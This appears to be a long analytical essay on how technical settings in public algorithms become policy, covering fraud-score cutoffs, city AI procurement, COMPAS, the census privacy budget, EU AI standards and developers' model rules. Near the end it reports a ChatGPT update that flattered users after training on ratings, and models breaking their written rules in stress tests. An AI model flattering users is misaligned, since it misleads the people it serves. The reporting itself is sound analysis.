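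The lower cutoff catches 300 more frauds than the higher one and flags 3,960 more honest people, or about 13 for each extra fraud. Somebody has to decide whether that is worth it. If the average fraud costs the public $2,000, the lower cutoff saves another $600,000, or about $150 for each additional honest person it flags, before the cost of the investigations. Many people would accept that trade if being flagged meant answering a short letter, but few would if it meant six weeks without money for rent.

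Technical work can narrow the choice. The vendor might improve the software so that it catches 800 frauds while flagging only 990 honest people, which would be better than either option. The agency can use data to measure how often an investigation delays a payment. But it would still have to decide how much delay for honest claimants it will accept to catch one more fraud, and it cannot learn that from data on past claims. Staffing also limits the choice, since a team that can handle 1,500 cases cannot use the lower cutoff, but the size of the team is a budget decision that officials could change.

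If the software comes with a preset cutoff, the vendor has made this decision for the agency. The vendor may have its own reasons to prefer a particular cutoff. For example, a company that advertises how much fraud it catches would benefit from a low one.

### How American cities acquire AI

*Procurement as Policy* came out in 2019, when agencies mostly bought predictive systems for particular tasks. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a city may acquire AI without even the ordinary purchasing process that Mulligan and Bamberger criticise. It draws on interviews with 19 employees of seven American cities, conducted between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the seven cities could not develop AI themselves.

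In a full competitive purchase, a city publishes its requirements, vendors submit proposals, and a committee scores them. The city then negotiates a contract, which in some places the city council must approve. This gives officials several chances to ask about training data or errors. Employees described various ways around the process:

- An employee can buy a cheap product with a government purchasing card if the price is below a set limit.
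- A city can "piggyback" on a contract that another government has already negotiated, often without adding terms of its own.
- A company, foundation or university can donate a system.
- Staff can use a free service such as ChatGPT, whose developer decides how it behaves.

The price limits are supposed to reserve scrutiny for the riskiest purchases, but the price of an AI tool is a poor guide to the harm it can do. One employee used a free transcription service that could have given the vendor confidential information about residents. An IT director said his department often learned of cheap purchases only after other departments had made them.

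*Want Accountable AI in Government?* (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025) describes a case with higher stakes, in which the New Orleans police used Palantir software to help decide where to send officers. The public learned of this only in 2018. Palantir had donated the software, so the agreement did not go through the city council's usual debate and vote. Key officials and council members did not know about it. Companies also add AI features to products that a city already uses, sometimes without telling its staff.

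Even when cities bought systems through formal purchasing, they sometimes failed to ask important questions. Johnson and colleagues found that cities often had to sign a contract before they could try a system, and some employees regretted the terms once problems appeared. One city bought a chatbot without discussing with the vendor whether it might give residents false information. Another had trouble reaching a vendor and discovered that its contract included only five support calls.

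Three of the seven cities had set up separate reviews of AI, which could cover free and donated tools as well as purchases. In one, every request already passed through a central online system, so staff were fairly confident of catching new AI products. Cities that let the police or schools buy their own technology would find this harder to copy.

The interviews are good evidence that these routes exist, but not of how common each one is. The researchers recruited cities through personal contacts, the sample leaned towards large cities, and they did not interview vendors or residents. This evidence is not enough to support Johnson, Silva and Heidari's claim that most guidance on responsible purchasing does not apply to the majority of AI acquisitions. Still, a city that improves only its formal bidding process will not affect how it acquires a donated policing system like the one in New Orleans.

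### Amsterdam's welfare score

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems by developing its own system, Smart Check, to help decide which welfare applications to investigate. Officials consulted outside experts and a council that represents welfare recipients, and the council opposed the project. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, published a detailed account of the project in June 2025 with *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*, after the city gave the journalists access to the model and its data.

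The developers left nationality and gender out of the data the software used to score applicants. An early version still wrongly flagged people with a migrant background more often than others when they tested it. They then gave some past cases more weight in the training data, and the difference shrank. But when the city tried the system on real applications in 2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. The city ended the project that year.

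Amsterdam had to choose a target variable, training data and a threshold, just as a vendor would have. The resulting system was still not fair, but because the city had done this work itself, officials could see what was going wrong and stop before using the software across the city. The welfare recipients on the council had asked whether the city should score applicants at all, a more basic question that could not be settled with better training data.

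### Human judgment and validated tools

Supporters of risk scores can reply that officials make the same choices without software, only less visibly. A judge who decides whether to release someone before trial has her own idea of danger, drawn from cases she happens to remember. She also has a threshold for detention, though she may never have stated it. If she jails someone who would have stayed out of trouble, she will never find out. In the Loomis case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court similarly observed that officials often set treatment and supervision by intuition or habit, without tested facts.

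In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used New York City arrest records to compare judges' release decisions with the predictions of a model they had built. Their simulation suggested that the city could have jailed up to 42 percent fewer defendants before trial with no increase in the failures they measured, mainly missed court dates. This is a strong argument against abandoning scores and simply trusting judges. A researcher can also run the same model on thousands of old cases and see exactly whom it would have released, which nobody can do with a judge.

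The reply is weaker as a defence of how governments buy software. Researchers can test a model only if they have access to it or its scores, and most of the agencies that Brauneis and Goodman contacted could not or would not provide the algorithm. A vendor's mistake, such as an error in benefits software, also affects far more people than one official's mistake.

Studies of COMPAS suggest that it predicts moderately well. A common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than one who did not, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A second California study, in 2010, found a value of 0.70 for new offences in general, which is the conventional standard for an acceptable tool, but a lower value for violent crime. New York's study also judged the score for reoffending satisfactory. But Abrahamson cited a 2014 study by Sheldon Zhang and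 colleagues in which gender, age, age at first arrest, and number of earlier arrests predicted new arrests as well as COMPAS did. If a published formula using only those four facts works as well, a state loses little accuracy by refusing to buy a secret one.

Validation also leaves open which kind of fairness a score should meet. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants whom the police did not arrest again within two years, 45 percent of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. Northpointe answered that the scores were fair because Black and white defendants with the same score went on to have similar rates of new arrests. Both described the data accurately. Researchers later proved that when two groups have different arrest rates, an imperfect score generally cannot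 have equal error rates for both groups and also correspond to the same likelihood of arrest in each. A government that buys such a score has to decide which kind of fairness it wants, or accept the vendor's decision.

Even a tool that predicts well may have little effect on decisions. Kentucky passed a law in 2011 that required judges to consider a risk score before deciding on release. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that the share of defendants released rose only slightly, and that the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. A validation study would not have revealed this, because it tests the scores, not how judges use them.

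## The privacy setting in the US census

The US Census Bureau designed its own software to protect the privacy of people in the 2020 census, whereas agencies that buy scoring software often get the vendor's threshold with it. The Bureau spent several years showing outsiders how its software would affect the published figures. Much of the argument that followed was about epsilon, a number that controls how much random error the Bureau adds. A lower epsilon gives people more privacy but makes the figures less accurate.

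### Why the Bureau adds random error

Title 13, a federal law, forbids the Census Bureau to publish anything that would let readers identify an individual's answers. But the Bureau publishes figures for census blocks, some of which have only a few residents. States combine these blocks into election districts of equal population, and the federal government uses census figures to distribute hundreds of billions of dollars.

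Census figures for small places can reveal individual people's answers. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance for the 2020 Census* (2021) gives the example of a man called Bob who lives alone on his block and reports his race as "Some Other Race". Without protection, anyone who knew his address could find his answer in the table for that block. If Bob had a neighbour, one table might not be enough, but the Bureau publishes many tables, and a computer can combine them to work out each resident's age, sex and race, much like solving a Sudoku.

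Bureau staff tried this on their own 2010 tables. According to the National Academies' *2020 Census Data Products* (2020), they inferred 308,745,538 records, one for each person in the census, with their block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. They then matched these records with outside data. *Transparent Privacy is Principled Privacy* (2020) reports that this exposed up to 17 percent of the population. The Bureau kept the details confidential, and the demographer Steven Ruggles argued that chance could explain many of the matches. The danger to somebody like Bob does not depend on the exact percentage, though.

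The Census Bureau had worried for decades that someone could identify individuals from its published tables. In 1930 it stopped publishing some tables for small areas, and in 1970 it withheld whole tables when too few people lived in a place. From 1990 it swapped the records of some households with those of similar households nearby. It never revealed how many it swapped, because that might have helped someone undo the swaps. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell how much error the method introduced, and many treated the published figures as exact.

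### What epsilon measures

Differential privacy, which the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, is a mathematical limit on what published figures can reveal about any one person. Roughly, the Census Bureau should be about as likely to publish a given set of figures whether or not that person's record is in the data. A number called epsilon (ε) sets how close the two probabilities must be.

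Formally, let M be a procedure that turns data into published figures with some randomness. It is ε-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and every set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Here e is about 2.718. With an epsilon of 0.1, no result can be more than 1.11 times as likely with Bob's record as without it. An epsilon of 1 raises the limit to 2.72 times. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Bob is in the data. After seeing the figures, she can be at most 52.5 percent sure if epsilon is 0.1, or 73 percent sure if it is 1. This holds even if she already knows everyone else's answers.

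For a simple count, a statistician can meet this limit by adding an error drawn from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls equally on both sides. One person changes a count by at most 1, so the distribution needs a scale of 1/ε. The typical error, measured by the standard deviation, is then √2/ε, or about 1.4 people when ε is 1 and 14 people when ε is 0.1.

| | Epsilon 1 | Epsilon 0.1 |
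|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the error | 1.4 people | 14 people |
| As a share of a block of 10 | 14% | 141% |
| As a share of a town of 10,000 | 0.014% | 0.14% |
| Where 95% of published counts for the block fall | 7 to 13 | −20 to 40 |
| Where 95% of published counts for the town fall | 9,997 to 10,003 | 9,970 to 10,030 |

At epsilon 0.1, the block count is useless and has an 18 percent chance of being negative, but the town count is good enough for almost any purpose.

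This works only if the statistician counts the town directly. If she adds up 1,000 blocks of 10 people, each with its own error at epsilon 1, the errors partly cancel, but the error in the total still has a standard deviation of about 45 people. She could publish both the town's count and the blocks' counts, but every resident would then be in two published counts, and the epsilons add up, so publishing both at epsilon 1 uses a total of 2. The Bureau calls the total a privacy-loss budget because it has to divide that total among all the figures it wants to publish.

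### How the 2020 method differed

The Bureau's system, the TopDown Algorithm, took thousands of such counts at every level, from states down to counties, neighbourhoods and blocks. The California Department of Finance's *Disclosure Avoidance Through Differential Privacy* explains that the errors came from a discrete Gaussian distribution, a bell curve of whole numbers, and that their size depended on how much of the budget each question and level received. The Bureau tracked the budget with a variant of differential privacy that suits bell-curve errors, then converted the result to the epsilon it announced. The conversion adds a tiny extra allowance to the formula above.

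To produce a plausible census, the software then replaced negative numbers and fractions with whole numbers of people and made the blocks add up to counties and the counties to states. This step created a bias in which small groups tended to come out too big and large ones too small. If the software raised a block's count from −4 to 0, for example, it had to take four people from somewhere else, usually a place with a larger count.

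The Bureau also chose to publish each state's total population exactly as counted, because that number determines how many seats the state gets in the House of Representatives. It did the same for the number of housing units in each block and the number of occupied prisons, dormitories and similar facilities. It added random error to every population count below the state level. In 2010 the Bureau had left the total population of each block unchanged, so adding error to the totals for towns and counties was a new policy, whatever value of epsilon it chose.

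### What people wanted from the data

State officials and voting-rights lawyers wanted accurate block counts because they use them to build districts. In a 2021 study, Christopher Kenny and colleagues at Harvard drew simulated districts with the Bureau's test data and concluded that the errors could distort the districts' populations and racial make-up. They warned that there might be no epsilon low enough for privacy and high enough for redistricting.

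The U.S. Department of Commerce's court filing *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Supplement* (2021) records that other researchers disputed this. Two Princeton researchers questioned the conclusions about districts, and a group of computer scientists thought the study made a basic mistake about privacy. Kenny and colleagues had shown that they could still guess voters' race from their names and addresses using the protected data, but differential privacy does not try to prevent guesses based on facts about groups. In Montana, where 89.4 percent of people reported in 2010 that they were white, a stranger could guess that a resident was white and probably be right, even if that resident had never filled in a census form. The computer scientists had the better argument about what the method promises, although people whose race is guessed correctly may not care how the guess was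 made.

Small communities had more to lose from the errors than big ones. The National Congress of American Indians, which represents tribal governments, feared that the figures for tribal areas would be unusable. It asked the Bureau to publish state-level data for these areas without added error, as it did for state populations, but the Bureau refused. Local organisers trying to persuade people to fill in the census also wondered why they should bother if the results would be so noisy.

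Ruggles and other researchers who study small populations wanted the Bureau to keep the data detailed. Computer scientists such as Dwork supported differential privacy but wanted the Bureau to release its "noisy measurements", the counts after it added random error but before its software removed the negative numbers. They could have used these to calculate how uncertain each figure was.

### How the setting changed

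The Bureau tested several budgets, each divided between data on people and data on housing:

| Version | People | Housing | Total epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data before April 2021 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Main test data, April 2021 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 |
| Final redistricting data, June 2021 | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 |

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Sets Key Parameters to Protect Privacy in 2020 Census Results* (2021) links the last increase in epsilon to comments on the April data. Users had asked for better figures on race and ethnicity, on towns, and on how many homes were occupied, so the Bureau allocated more of the privacy budget to those. It also made changes that did not involve epsilon. After users noticed that figures for tribal areas had become less accurate, staff changed how the software grouped places and adjusted its later steps to reduce the bias between large and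 small places. The Bureau refused requests for nearly perfect block counts, which would have left almost no protection.

Because epsilon is an exponent, raising it from 12.2 to 19.61 makes the ratio that the formula allows about 1,650 times larger. At 19.61 the ratio is more than 300 million, so the formula would allow Alice to go from a coin toss to near certainty about Bob. Ruggles told reporters that the inventors of differential privacy would regard such a high value as "pointless", according to News Center Maine. He had a point about the formal guarantee, which is very weak at this level. However, the guarantee describes the worst case, in which an attacker combines every noisy count and already knows almost everything else. The Bureau had spread the budget over a great many counts, so any one block's figures could still be quite uncertain. Bob probably had more protection than the formula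 shows, although the formula was meant to make such guesses unnecessary.

A committee made up entirely of senior career officials at the Bureau chose the final value of the privacy setting. Nobody had elected them, and Congress had never said how much accuracy it would give up for privacy. But they had published their proposals and responded to comments, which is more than most agencies that bought risk scores did.

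### Alabama's lawsuit

In March 2021 Alabama sued to stop the Bureau from using differential privacy in its redistricting data, arguing that the Bureau had "manipulated" figures it was legally obliged to provide. The complaint was understandable, since states need to know where people live to draw districts of equal population. But the Bureau had been changing block-level records since 1990 without telling states how much.

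In June 2021 three federal judges refused to block the method, partly because the Bureau had not yet released any redistricting data that could have harmed Alabama. The state later dropped the case, and states drew their new districts with the protected figures. No court decided whether the Bureau had given adequate reasons for its choice of method or epsilon.

### What the demonstration data showed

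From 2018 to 2021 the Bureau released six sets of demonstration data, made by running versions of the new software on the 2010 census. It also published the source code, but a county planner who could not read code could look up her own county in the demonstration data and compare the result with the figures she had used for years. Abdu, Chambers and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency and Participation through the Handoff Lens*, count this exercise as a success because the Bureau changed its design after users at a workshop found that the software distorted the data when it removed negative counts.

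Even so, the planner could not isolate the effect of the new method, because the published 2010 figures already contained swapped records. The Bureau's staff compared the new software's output with the unswapped records, which they had to keep confidential. Outsiders therefore couldn't work out whether the new method was more accurate than the old one, the question many users cared about most. The Bureau also refused at first to release the noisy measurements, because it worried that more than one version of the census would confuse the public. It released a set based on the 2010 data in April 2023, long after the states had received their redistricting figures.

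Abdu and colleagues study the change as a "handoff", an idea that one of them, Deirdre Mulligan, developed with the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. When a new component takes over a task, the system may appear to do the same job while its values change. For example, a passcode and a fingerprint reader both keep strangers out of a phone, but replacing the passcode with the reader gives the manufacturer a different role and exposes the owner to different threats. To find such changes, Mulligan and Nissenbaum ask what the system does, what its parts are, where they connect, how they act on each other, and what prompted the change.

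Swapping and differential privacy both protected people's census answers. Swapping relied on secrecy and the judgment of the Census Bureau's statisticians, while differential privacy relied on a mathematical guarantee and gave computer scientists much more influence. Differential privacy also let the Bureau publish how its software worked without weakening the protection. Abdu and colleagues add that the new method served the Bureau's own interests, because a formal guarantee would help it answer anyone who later blamed it for a breach.

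Their main criticism is that epsilon drew attention away from other choices. People could argue about whether it should be 4.5 or 19.61, but they had little say over whether the law required this kind of protection at all, or which figures should stay exact. The changes to the figures for tribal areas show that the public did influence more than the value of epsilon. But the Bureau made those changes within a plan it had already adopted, and it had turned down the tribes' request for exact figures. The demonstration data made the trade-off between privacy and accuracy unusually visible politically, but the earlier decisions were much less visible.

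Publishing more information did not make people trust the Bureau more. Many users learned for the first time that it had altered the data in earlier censuses too. Others could not follow the explanations. The National Congress of American Indians complained in 2022 that the Bureau's consultations with tribal leaders were far too advanced for a lay audience. Abdu and colleagues conclude that communities need experts whom they already trust to explain the material. This seems right, though their study relies on public documents, so it cannot show how many people would have taken part with such help.

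### The 2026 ban on random error

In 2025 America First Legal, a conservative law group, sued over the 2020 method to force the Bureau to issue new census results. A court ruled that the suit came too late. The group filed again and is still challenging another of the Bureau's statistical techniques, as Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports.

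The Trump administration then settled the question for future censuses, at least for now. On 4 June 2026 the U.S. Department of Commerce, which oversees the Bureau, issued an order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), that bans "noise infusion", meaning the addition of random values to data. The Bureau must instead prefer "coarsening", such as rounding figures or combining small places, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) interprets the ban to cover record swapping and synthetic data too. The 2030 census therefore cannot use either the 2020 method or the one before it.

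The department says it wants to give the public accurate information and maintain confidence in official figures. Coarsening has an advantage here, because a figure for a group of blocks can be exact, while a figure with random error is usually slightly wrong. But someone can subtract one exact figure from another and expose information about people. If the Bureau published exact counts for a town and for a school district that covered all of the town except one house, anyone could calculate how many people lived in that house. To prevent this, the Bureau would have to withhold one of the counts or make both much less detailed.

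John Abowd, who led the adoption of differential privacy as the Bureau's chief scientist, told NPR, in a report published by Michigan Public, that the 2030 redistricting data would need a complete redesign and that most mapmakers would probably find it unusable. Abowd has an interest in defending his own system, but Bureau officials also conceded in August that the ban would make some data impossible to publish, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026). The small places that complained about the errors in 2020 are the most likely to lose their figures.

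The order took effect at once. The Census Project's *Standard Deviations* (2026) explains that it did not have to go through public notice and comment because the department issued it as an internal directive. Career officials had consulted for years before deciding in 2021 how much accuracy to trade for privacy. In 2026 the secretary of commerce, who answers to an elected president, made a new decision without consulting the public.

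The Data Foundation's *Department of Commerce’s Order on Disclosure Avoidance (DAO 216-26)* (2026) takes no position on whether the order should stand. It argues that accountable policymakers may legitimately decide how much accuracy the public should give up for privacy, but that statisticians should decide how to achieve that balance. This distinction counts against part of the order. A secretary who wanted more accurate figures could have told the Bureau to use a higher epsilon. The department instead banned random error at any setting, which also decided a technical question and may produce less useful data for the same amount of privacy.

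The administration is considering other changes to the 2030 census, including a question about citizenship. People could comment on the proposals until 13 October (Hardy, 2026, *Counted*). If the Bureau adds the citizenship question, it will have to protect another sensitive answer with fewer methods available.

The Bureau plans to release demonstration data for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and ask for feedback before choosing a method. Users will be able to say which places the Bureau should combine and which tables they most need, but the Bureau cannot act on requests to add random error unless the department changes the order. A new administration could revoke the order in 2029, a year before the count, and the Congress that takes office in January 2027 could try to overturn it sooner.

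## AI rules set by standards bodies and model developers

Elected politicians could overrule the Census Bureau's statisticians because the Bureau is part of the government, but private organisations make many other design choices that affect the public. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets general duties for companies that make high-risk AI systems and relies on private standards bodies for most of the detail. For general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, the developers write most of the rules on how the models behave.

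### How a standard fills in the AI Act

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes choosing job applicants, deciding on welfare claims and assessing criminal suspects. It also covers AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. Companies that provide these systems must manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy", among other duties. The Act does not define the appropriate level for a hiring program.

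The EU has regulated products in this way since 1985. Legislators set essential requirements, such as that a lift must not fall, and engineers write a technical standard specifying how strong the cables must be. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it asks one of three recognised organisations to write the standard and reviews the result. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, which makes it a harmonised standard with legal effect.

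A company that follows the standard then gets a presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission's 2025 request for AI standards, authorities must presume that a high-risk system meets the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, as far as the standard covers them. The company may instead show that it complies in some other way, but that is riskier and usually costs more. For most uses on the Act's list, the company also assesses its own system, without an outside inspector. The standard may therefore be the most detailed test that a hiring program has to pass.

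The rules on bias are an example of how much a standard may have to decide. Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases that are likely to harm people's fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take "appropriate measures" against them. The Commission asked for a standard with procedures for finding and addressing these biases. Two of the recognised organisations, CEN and CENELEC, assigned the work to their joint committee on AI, JTC 21. Its draft, prEN 18283, covers concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias.

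Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs as forklift drivers, and 60 of the men and 30 of the women have the necessary licence. A program that shortlists exactly those with a licence is unbiased as measured by error rates, because it makes no errors about either sex. It is heavily biased as measured by selection rates, because it picks men twice as often. If the company wants to shortlist 90 people and pick men and women equally often, it must drop 15 men who have a licence and add 15 women who don't.

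CEN and CENELEC have already adopted an international technical report on bias that describes both kinds of measure and leaves the choice to the reader. A European standard could likewise tell each company to pick a measure and write down why, which would let the company decide what counts as bias, or it could prescribe one measure, which would leave that decision to the committee. Judges who apply EU discrimination law would instead ask whether the employer had a good enough reason to require a licence, and they have no fixed numerical threshold for deciding that.

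The Commission's checklist for standards is hard to satisfy when a standard covers discrimination. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, have reproducible tests, and avoid interpreting the law. A committee can do all of this for a lift cable. But to write a reproducible test for discrimination, it has to choose a measure, and by choosing one it interprets what the law means by discrimination.

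### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that studies business lobbying, counted 143 members of JTC 21 for its January 2025 report *Bias Baked In* and found that 55 percent worked for companies or consultancies. The Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. The figures may differ partly because some of the "independents" are consultants, whom the Observatory counted with business. This is hard to check because the membership list omits employers, the Commission holds no official figures, and the committee's code of conduct restricts members from revealing who the other participants are or whom they work for.

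The number of seats is only a rough guide to influence. A large technology company can pay several engineers to attend meetings for years, while the European Trade Union Confederation receives an average of €366,000 a year from the EU for its standards work across all fields, and the main consumer group receives €1.37 million. Even so, the trade unions lead the committee's task group on inclusiveness, and an organisation for small businesses chairs the working group that drafts the standards on risk management and quality management. The European Commission (2025) told the Observatory that far more rights groups take part in AI standards than in standards for other products.

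Companies also have a good reason to sit on standards committees, because they know how the systems work and will have to apply the standard. A committee without them might write tests that nobody could carry out. This is a stronger reason to involve them in deciding how to measure error rates than in deciding which errors a job applicant should have to put up with.

### Access to the standards

Standards bodies own the copyright in their standards and sell copies, so someone who wants to know what the law requires in practice may have to buy a copy. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in favour of two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, which had asked the Commission for four standards, mainly on toy safety. The court held that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that the public interest in access to the law outweighed the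 Commission's reasons for refusing.

The ruling covers finished standards. The Commission argues that it doesn't apply to drafts or to the committee's minutes, because a draft has no legal effect until it is cited and minutes never become law. It adds that releasing these documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. In a letter of May 2026, the European Ombudsman pointed out that the court had taken no position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants. A job applicant can read the bias test after the Commission has approved it, but she may not be able to find out which tests the committee rejected or who argued against them.

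Members of the public can comment on a draft standard during the public enquiry, usually through their country's standards institute. The process resembles notice and comment in the United States, but the committee, unlike an American agency, only has to deal with the comments it receives and does not have to give the public its reasons.

The Commission proposed a new law on standards in October 2026. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the law would put standards developed under EU law in free public repositories and strengthen the duty to involve small businesses, academics and civil society. The Commission expects it to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. Parliament and the member states still have to agree to it.

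### A timetable that has slipped

The standards were supposed to be ready well before the duties they explain. This is how matters stand in December 2026, based mainly on European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), which its publisher last updated in October 2026:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Commission requests the standards |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the first deadline |
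| August 2025 | They miss the extended deadline |
| August 2026 | Original start date for most high-risk rules |
| October 2026 | First standard published, on quality management |
| 2 December 2027 | New start date for listed uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | New start date for AI in regulated products |

The committee is still working on the other standards, including the one on bias. Some of the delay comes from disagreement. The Commission's scientific service, the JRC, found that members often struggled to agree even on which standards they needed and what each should cover. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) tried to speed up the work by having a small group of already active experts finish the six most delayed drafts before the working groups gave final comments. That may have been necessary, but it gave more of the work to people who were already well placed to influence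 the standards.

The delay has also changed the law. In November 2025, the Commission proposed that the high-risk rules start only when standards and other support were available, according to a trade union newsletter (ETUC, 2025). The pace of a private committee would then have helped decide when people got their legal protection. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, in the amendments covered by the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) finds most of these amendments cosmetic and argues that the EU has mainly given itself more time.

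### Whether committees should decide questions of rights

According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, the EU's system was originally designed so that EU institutions make the political decisions and standards bodies make only technical ones. The bias example suggests that this division is hard to maintain when a product standard has to protect fundamental rights. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* similarly says that the standards bodies will have to use broad discretion in deciding how to protect such rights.

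Legislators can argue that they have no realistic alternative. A parliament cannot write a test for every kind of AI system, and a test written into a statute in 2024 might have been useless by 2026. They also have the final say over the standards. A dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found several problems. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard on AI management, because it was based on a fundamentally different idea of risk. Even after the Commission cites a standard, Parliament or a member state can formally object to it, and the Commission can withdraw it.

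The rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 is good evidence that this review is more than a formality. However, the Commission can refuse a standard much more easily than it can replace one. Its officials attend the committee's meetings but don't vote or draft, and it says it is not allowed to interfere with the technical content if the standard satisfies the law. When a law says only that measures must be "appropriate", several different standards may satisfy it. A late refusal would also leave companies without a standard shortly before their duties begin, which puts pressure on officials to accept a mediocre one.

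The Commission could write the rules itself, as what the Act calls common specifications. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so unless the finished standards proved inadequate. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants it to use this power for questions of safety and rights that the standards do not cover. At a hearing summarised by the EU advisory committee EESC (2026), Alejandro Moledo del Río of the European Disability Forum went further and said that the EU should not outsource harmonised standards at all. He recommended as a model the US Access Board, a federal agency that writes accessibility standards for buildings and technology and must publish its proposals for public comment.

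Some critics would keep private standards. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* calls for more independent and participatory oversight. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, see an important role for standards in encouraging good practice. A sensible compromise would be for standards committees to specify how to measure different kinds of bias, and for the Commission or Parliament to decide, after a public consultation, which kind matters most in hiring or welfare.

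The European Ombudsman closed her inquiry into the AI standards on 25 November 2026. Her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration and considered the Commission's review meaningful, but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency. Her finding concerns how the Commission behaved under the existing system, so it does not settle whether the EU should have given these questions to a committee.

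### How a developer's written rules become behaviour

European Parliament Research notes that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It instead points companies to a code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity and mostly covers safety, copyright and documentation. Developers largely decide whether a model will help someone write a political advertisement, or how it answers a question about abortion. The Knight Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, which treats an AI system as an embodiment of policy, warns that democracies may end up governed through corporate instruments like these if they don't think carefully about how to regulate.

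OpenAI publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec. Earlier versions set out a chain of command in which OpenAI's rules outranked the instructions of a business using the model, which outranked those of the person typing. OpenAI reorganised the document on 29 October 2026. According to its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), the guidance now follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. The company also dropped much of its detailed advice on style because it thinks more capable models need to use judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation.

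A model does not look up these rules as a clerk looks up a manual. Developers have to train it to behave as the document describes. OpenAI researchers published one method in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), by Melody Guan and colleagues:

1. They give a model a request, such as how to get into somebody else's bank account, together with the written policy on it. The model produces its reasoning about the policy and then an answer.
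2. A second model compares the answers with the policy and scores them, and the researchers keep the best ones.
3. They train the first model on these examples with the policy text removed, so that it learns to reason in this way without being shown the policy.
4. The model then tries many answers to new requests. The second model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely.

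Training makes the desired behaviour more likely but does not guarantee it, so a rule in the Model Spec is much less strict than a speed limiter. The scores used in training also affect behaviour more than the text of the rule does. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even though the Model Spec already ruled this out. The company explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, which had weakened the part that kept flattery in check. Only OpenAI could see how much weight it had given to the ratings, although the rule against flattery was public.

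Written rules also leave gaps, and training determines how models behave in them. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Jifan Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models from several companies on requests that forced a choice between two reasonable values. The models differed significantly on more than 70,000 of these requests. OpenAI's models broke the company's rules much more often on requests where they disagreed strongly with each other. The AI graders that checked the answers also often disagreed about what the rules required.

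A language model is less rigid than the software Grimmelmann described because it can apply an instruction as loose as "avoid harm", which restores some of an official's flexibility. But a police officer who waves a driver on is a public employee, and the driver's lawyer can question her about it. The new Model Spec gives the model more room for judgment, and OpenAI's training shapes that judgment. Readers will probably find its aims easier to understand than the old version's, but they will have more trouble predicting what the model does in a particular case.

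### What public input has changed

Developers have sometimes asked the public what the rules should be. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit group, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. The researchers turned the most popular ones into a constitution and trained a small model on it. The public's constitution shared about half of its ideas with Anthropic's, and put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. In tests, this model showed less bias than one trained on the company's constitution and was about as capable.

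Anthropic did not adopt the public's constitution for its products, but in 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for people with disabilities, to the rules for Claude 3.

In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to difficult questions, then compared their rankings with what its Model Spec implied. The rankings mostly agreed with the document. OpenAI turned the main disagreements into proposed changes, accepted some, postponed others and rejected a few.

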